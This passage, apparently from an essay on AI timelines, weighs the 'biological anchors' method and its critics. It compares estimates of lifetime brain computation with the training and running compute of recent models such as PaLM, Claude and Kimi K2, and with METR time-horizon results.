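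The defender also argues, more convincingly, that averaging several estimates cancels their errors only if each one has some connection to the right answer. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 1e21 ancestors alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm, and that total has no clear connection to training a neural network. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the result barely changes if only the human brain anchor is kept, with a horizon of hours to days. But Yudkowsky was objecting to the human brain anchor, so this shows only that the stranger anchors didn't skew the result.

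Karnofsky makes a more modest case for the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the date. The 2050s have held up well as a rough latest date. The brain figure can be much less accurate for this purpose, since an upper limit can be far above the true value and still be correct.

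### Current models against a lifetime of brain computation

Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds. In that time, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 1e24 FLOP, one at 1e18 performs 1e27, and one at 1e25 performs 1e34.

Google's PaLM language model, from 2022, took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, more than a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second would use in a lifetime. It was nowhere near able to replace a skilled adult. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 1e26 FLOP. These include some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. A commenter there adds that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan wrote "most".

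Training a model with 1e26 FLOP takes as much computation as a human brain performs in a hundred lifetimes, if the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s. The same training run equals one lifetime if the brain runs at 1e17 FLOP/s, a tenth of a lifetime at 1e18, and a hundred-millionth at 1e25.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks the model completes half the time. In February 2026 Alexander put the time horizons of the best models in the range of hours, close to a full day. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of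 2.3 either way. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

It would be very odd for a model to do hours of expert work with a hundred-millionth of the computation that work requires. These results are strong evidence against treating the top of the roadmap's range as a requirement for AI, even if a faithful copy of a brain might need that much. But we can't use them to choose between 1e15 and 1e17, because nobody knows how efficiently today's training methods use computation compared with a growing child's brain.

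Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so they also need adjusting for algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since then, 1e26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7e28 FLOP in 2020. That is above her median for the lifetime anchor but about three orders of magnitude below her median for the short-horizon anchor, a gap that would take about three more years to close at the measured rate of growth.

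### Running costs

The running cost of a current model is lower still. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word. Each active parameter costs about two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 6.4e10. At an assumed output of 50 tokens a second, one copy needs

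2 × 3.2e10 × 50 = 3.2e12 FLOP/s.

About 300 copies of Kimi K2 could run on 1e15 FLOP/s. This estimate leaves out the extra computation needed for long documents, and the strongest models of 2026 are probably larger, though their developers don't publish the sizes. But even a model with a hundred times as many active parameters would need only 3.2e14 FLOP/s to run at the same speed. The gap is wider in Cotra's units, FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second covers three or four words, or about five tokens, so Kimi K2 uses about 3e11 FLOP in that time, while Cotra centred her estimate for a transformative model on 1e16.

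This comparison leaves out some of the brain's work, such as walking, handling objects and making sense of a moving scene, which a text model doesn't do. In Moravec's landscape of human abilities, these were the peaks, the abilities hardest for computers to match. A good score on software tasks is weak evidence of how much computing power they would need.

People also learn from far less data. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Someone who read three or four words a second for thirty years without sleeping would read about 3.5 billion words, less than a three-thousandth of that amount of text. The brain may use its extra computation to learn more from each experience, and an AI that had to learn a new job as quickly as a person does might need a similar amount.

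A lifetime total also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth. Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP counts the computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history, but a developer would need to repeat only some unknown fraction of it. Training text already provides part of what evolution produced, because people with evolved brains wrote it.
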